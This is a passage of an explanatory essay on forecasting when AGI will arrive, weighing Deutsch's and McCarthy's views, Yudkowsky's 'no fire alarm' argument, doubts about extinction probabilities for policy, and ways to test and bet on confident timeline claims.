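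Someone who accepts that the missing idea is unpredictable should avoid extreme probabilities. Suppose finding it is as hard as settling a typical famous conjecture, which has about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled each year. The chance of finding it within seven years would be 1 − (169/170)⁷, or about 4%. That is more than 40 times Bouchard's figure for AGI itself.

Bouchard could reply that people would still have to develop the idea once they had it. A commenter argued that in 2018 the approach behind today's chatbots was little more than a paper or two, and seven years later systems built on it were winning gold medals at the mathematical olympiad. Bouchard replied that those seven years had not produced AGI. That is true, but developers now have far more computing power and better tools than in 2018. One case in which seven years brought enormous progress, but not quite AGI, can't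 support odds of less than one in a thousand.

Multiplying the chances of many separate steps can also produce a very low figure. The 2023 essay *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* multiplied the chances of ten steps and got 0.4%, which works out to an average (geometric mean) of 58% per step. At 80% per step the result would be 11%, so a little too much pessimism at each step can make the estimate far too low. Some of the steps may also be unnecessary. The essay gave a 40% chance to finding ways for machines to learn faster than people do. A commenter objected that people learn most physical skills from scratch in ten years, and the deadline was 20 years away. Removing that step raises the estimate to 1%.

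### Can Deutsch say that AGI is not imminent?

Deutsch's statement that AGI isn't imminent sounds like what he himself calls prophecy.

The best defence of David Deutsch's claim that there is no sign of AGI is that it describes the present rather than predicting the future. The claim could be true the day before someone has the idea that makes AGI possible. In a 2012 essay in *Aeon*, which Gizmodo's *Will philosophy unlock the puzzle that is artificial intelligence* summarises, he argued that six decades of research had made almost no progress towards AGI. But he allowed at the end that a single idea might be all that was missing, though it would have to be one of the best ideas anyone had ever had, which leaves open when AGI might arrive.

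Deutsch can also defend the claim that progress in AI isn't progress in AGI. The claim meets his own test for a legitimate prediction because it follows from an explanation of how programs work. Like Poincaré's claim about the Earth's absolute motion, it rules out only one kind of method. But a long series of failed experiments supported Poincaré's claim, whereas Deutsch relies on a theory of creativity that other researchers dispute. If the theory is wrong, today's AI could be the sign he says is missing.

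Deutsch's claim that AGI is "inevitable" is harder to defend. The laws of physics may allow AGI, but people still have to keep looking for it until they succeed. He would need to say "possible" instead, or add that condition.

Deutsch has at least said what would change his mind. In September 2025, Altman asked him about a future model, GPT-8, that worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could explain how it did so and why it chose that problem. Deutsch agreed that this would be a real AGI, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI*. The choice of problem matters most to him. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your* quotes his view that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations."

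### Does AGI need an idea nobody has had?

John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence, thought the field needed at least one stroke of genius to reach human-level AI. People quote several versions of his estimate of what AGI would take. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of early AI forecasts, traced it to a 1977 article: "What you want is 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project". McCarthy wanted the Einsteins first, and thought AGI would take between five and 500 years. A longer version of the quote, in Guillén Torres's *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, adds two Maxwells and five Faradays and dates the remark to 1978. Muehlhauser found no source earlier than 1977 for the five-to-500-year range, but McCarthy had already used it in December 1972, in notes asking the Pentagon to keep funding his laboratory. He wrote there that human-level AI might take only a few years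 after the stroke of genius.

His joke expressed his uncertainty better than a single date would have. Most of his colleagues were more definite. Of 67 computer scientists surveyed in 1972, 59% expected human-level AI within 50 years, or by 2022.

If McCarthy was right that AGI needs breakthroughs like Einstein's, a forecaster today is like a physicist in 1910 waiting for a new theory of gravity. If AGI needs only more of what already works, predicting it is more like predicting the Moon landing in 1961, when engineers already knew the principles.

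There is good evidence that AI still lacks abilities that AGI would need. Hassabis, who expects AGI by 2029, said in April 2026 that AI models don't keep learning from experience after training, lose track of information during long tasks, and still make elementary reasoning mistakes, according to Tom's Guide. People also learn from far fewer examples than AI does. METR's results suggest that AI has weak judgement too.

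Those who expect AGI from current methods can point out that similar gaps have closed before. In October 2025 Bouchard remarked that language models had produced no new scientific discovery, despite all the text they had generated, and expected AI agents to improve slowly. Within a year, agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The tasks that AI can complete have also grown steadily longer. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what task length would amount to fully automated coding, or whether any length would. McCarthy had doubted that such a measure existed at all, and he answered "No" in his lecture slides to the question of whether there is a Moore's law for AI.

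The mathematical results of 2026 count strongly against the view that AI trained in this way can only rearrange what people already know. They are weaker evidence about AGI, because people chose the problems and a computer could check every step of the Riemann proof. Deutsch could therefore compare the search for a proof to chess, where the program also has a fixed goal and a definite test of success. The comparison is fair, but if any result that somebody can check is treated like chess, hardly any achievement could count against his theory. Most desk jobs include work that no computer can check, such as deciding which project deserves money, and an AI must do that work well to meet LEAP's definition of AGI.

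I think the choice between a new idea and more of the same is too stark.

Hassabis's gaps are easy to describe, though nobody has fully closed them. Researchers can already say they want a model that keeps learning after training, whereas nobody in 1900 could have asked for a theory in which simultaneity depends on the observer. Their position is closer to Szilard's in 1933, when he knew what property he needed an element to have but not whether any element had it. Researchers may also need several modest ideas instead of one great one, and AI may help find them.

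### Waiting for the experts to agree

Yudkowsky concluded from the Wright and Fermi stories that if experts can't recognise a breakthrough until it is very close, people who wait for them to agree before preparing for AGI will probably start too late.

Yudkowsky compared judging whether AGI is near to a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who ignored it. A fire alarm solves this problem because everybody hears it and knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky argued that AGI will have no such alarm, since people can always say that an impressive result only shows the task was easier than it looked. Some people did consider that explanation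 after the Riemann proof.

This is a good reason to prepare without waiting for a consensus, but it doesn't show that AGI is near, and Yudkowsky didn't claim that it did. As a partial remedy, one reader of his essay suggested asking researchers in advance what event would convince them and how much warning it would give. They would then find it harder to explain the event away.

Yudkowsky had tried something similar at a conference where a panel of well-known AI researchers mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two hesitant answers. One was a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other was a score of 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, which test common sense with ambiguous pronouns. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the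 suitcase because it is too big", for example, the AI must work out whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase.

Both answers held up for two years, although programs reached 90% on Winograd schemas by the end of 2019. So experts can sometimes rule out a specific achievement over a short period. Yudkowsky's stronger point was that the panel struggled to name such achievements. Anyone who can say what AI won't do in ten years should be able to name many less impressive things that it won't do in two.

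### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in July 2024 that estimates of the chance of AI wiping out humanity are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers base their probabilities on past cases, and astronomers can calculate the risk from an asteroid using a well-tested theory. Forecasters of extinction by AI have no past cases and no such theory, so they have only their own judgement. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, and months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap.

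A good record on other questions doesn't help much, because mistakes about rare events barely change a forecaster's score. If the true chance of something is 0.1% and a forecaster says 1%, the estimate is ten times too high, but it worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.00008.

This objection applies less to AGI timelines, because a 50% chance of AGI by a given year isn't tiny, and people can check forecasts of the stages along the way. Narayanan himself co-wrote the paper by Murphy and colleagues, whose panel collects such forecasts.

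A common reply is that if governments do nothing because the estimates are unreliable, they are acting as if the risk were low. The blogger Scott Alexander has also defended giving probabilities for one-off events, because a listener learns something from "1%" or "40%" that they wouldn't from "I don't know". Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be useful whether the risk is large or negligible. That works for measures with small downsides, such as requiring companies to report accidents, but it doesn't settle whether to halt the development of advanced AI, as Lifland and colleagues want. If the downsides of a halt are a twentieth as large as the harm it would prevent, it is worthwhile only when the chance of that harm is above 5%. Deciding on a halt therefore requires at least a rough estimate of that chance.

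### Testing a confident claim

Readers can test any confident claim about future AI by asking what kind of forecast it is, what would count against it, how often similar things have happened, and who is making it and whether they would bet on it. A good claim to test is Lifland and colleagues' estimate of a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

A confident claim about future AI is a forecast of a named goal, based largely on trends. It doesn't specify what the AI will discover or how it will work, so the argument that nobody can predict new ideas doesn't refute it. That argument does apply if reaching the goal requires a new idea that continuing the trends wouldn't produce.

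The deadline makes the claim easy to check, and "all white-collar work" is demanding enough that people should notice if it comes true. The forecasters also expect AI to surpass the best human research teams in 2027, so readers will have some evidence before the deadline. But the forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. If companies agree to a pause in 2027, the forecasters can say that this condition wasn't met.

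Davidson's preferred version of the rule gives a base rate of about 1 in 370 for AGI arriving in the next year, counting 70 years of failure since 1956. Raising that to 50% takes evidence about 370 times as likely if AGI is about to arrive as if it isn't. AI's recent achievements, which the rule leaves out, could supply much of that evidence. But the forecasters say their biggest single reason is a METR report estimating that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, and outsiders can't fully check that estimate. The forecasters use it to calculate that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7.

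The forecasters' record is mixed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. Progress then went faster than they expected. In August 2026, even their fastest forecast gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up they believed had happened by November. They deserve credit for publishing these mistakes, but errors in both directions within two years suggest that their range should be wider. They don't sell AI, so they have less reason than Musk to impress investors, but they want a pause, and predicting an early date helps their case for one. Hassabis has acknowledged a similar motive, saying he meant some of his urgent language to make governments take AI more seriously.

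An ordinary bet on AGI is awkward because money may matter much less to the forecaster who wins it once AGI has arrived. The sceptic can solve this by paying first. Suppose the forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by January 2028 and the sceptic gives it 5%. The sceptic pays $100 now, and the forecaster repays a larger sum in January 2028 if AGI hasn't arrived. Ignoring interest, any repayment between about $105 and $200 looks favourable to both. Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan made a bet of this kind in 2017 on whether AI would end the world before 2030. A forecaster who refuses such terms may have reasons other than doubt about the forecast, such as a shortage of cash, but should be able to say what they are.

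A reader who thinks METR's estimate has an even chance of being about right might put the chance at 50% if it is and 5% if it isn't, which averages to about 27%. A reader who goes as low as 1% needs a specific reason, beyond the unpredictability of discoveries, to reject both the measurement and the trend.
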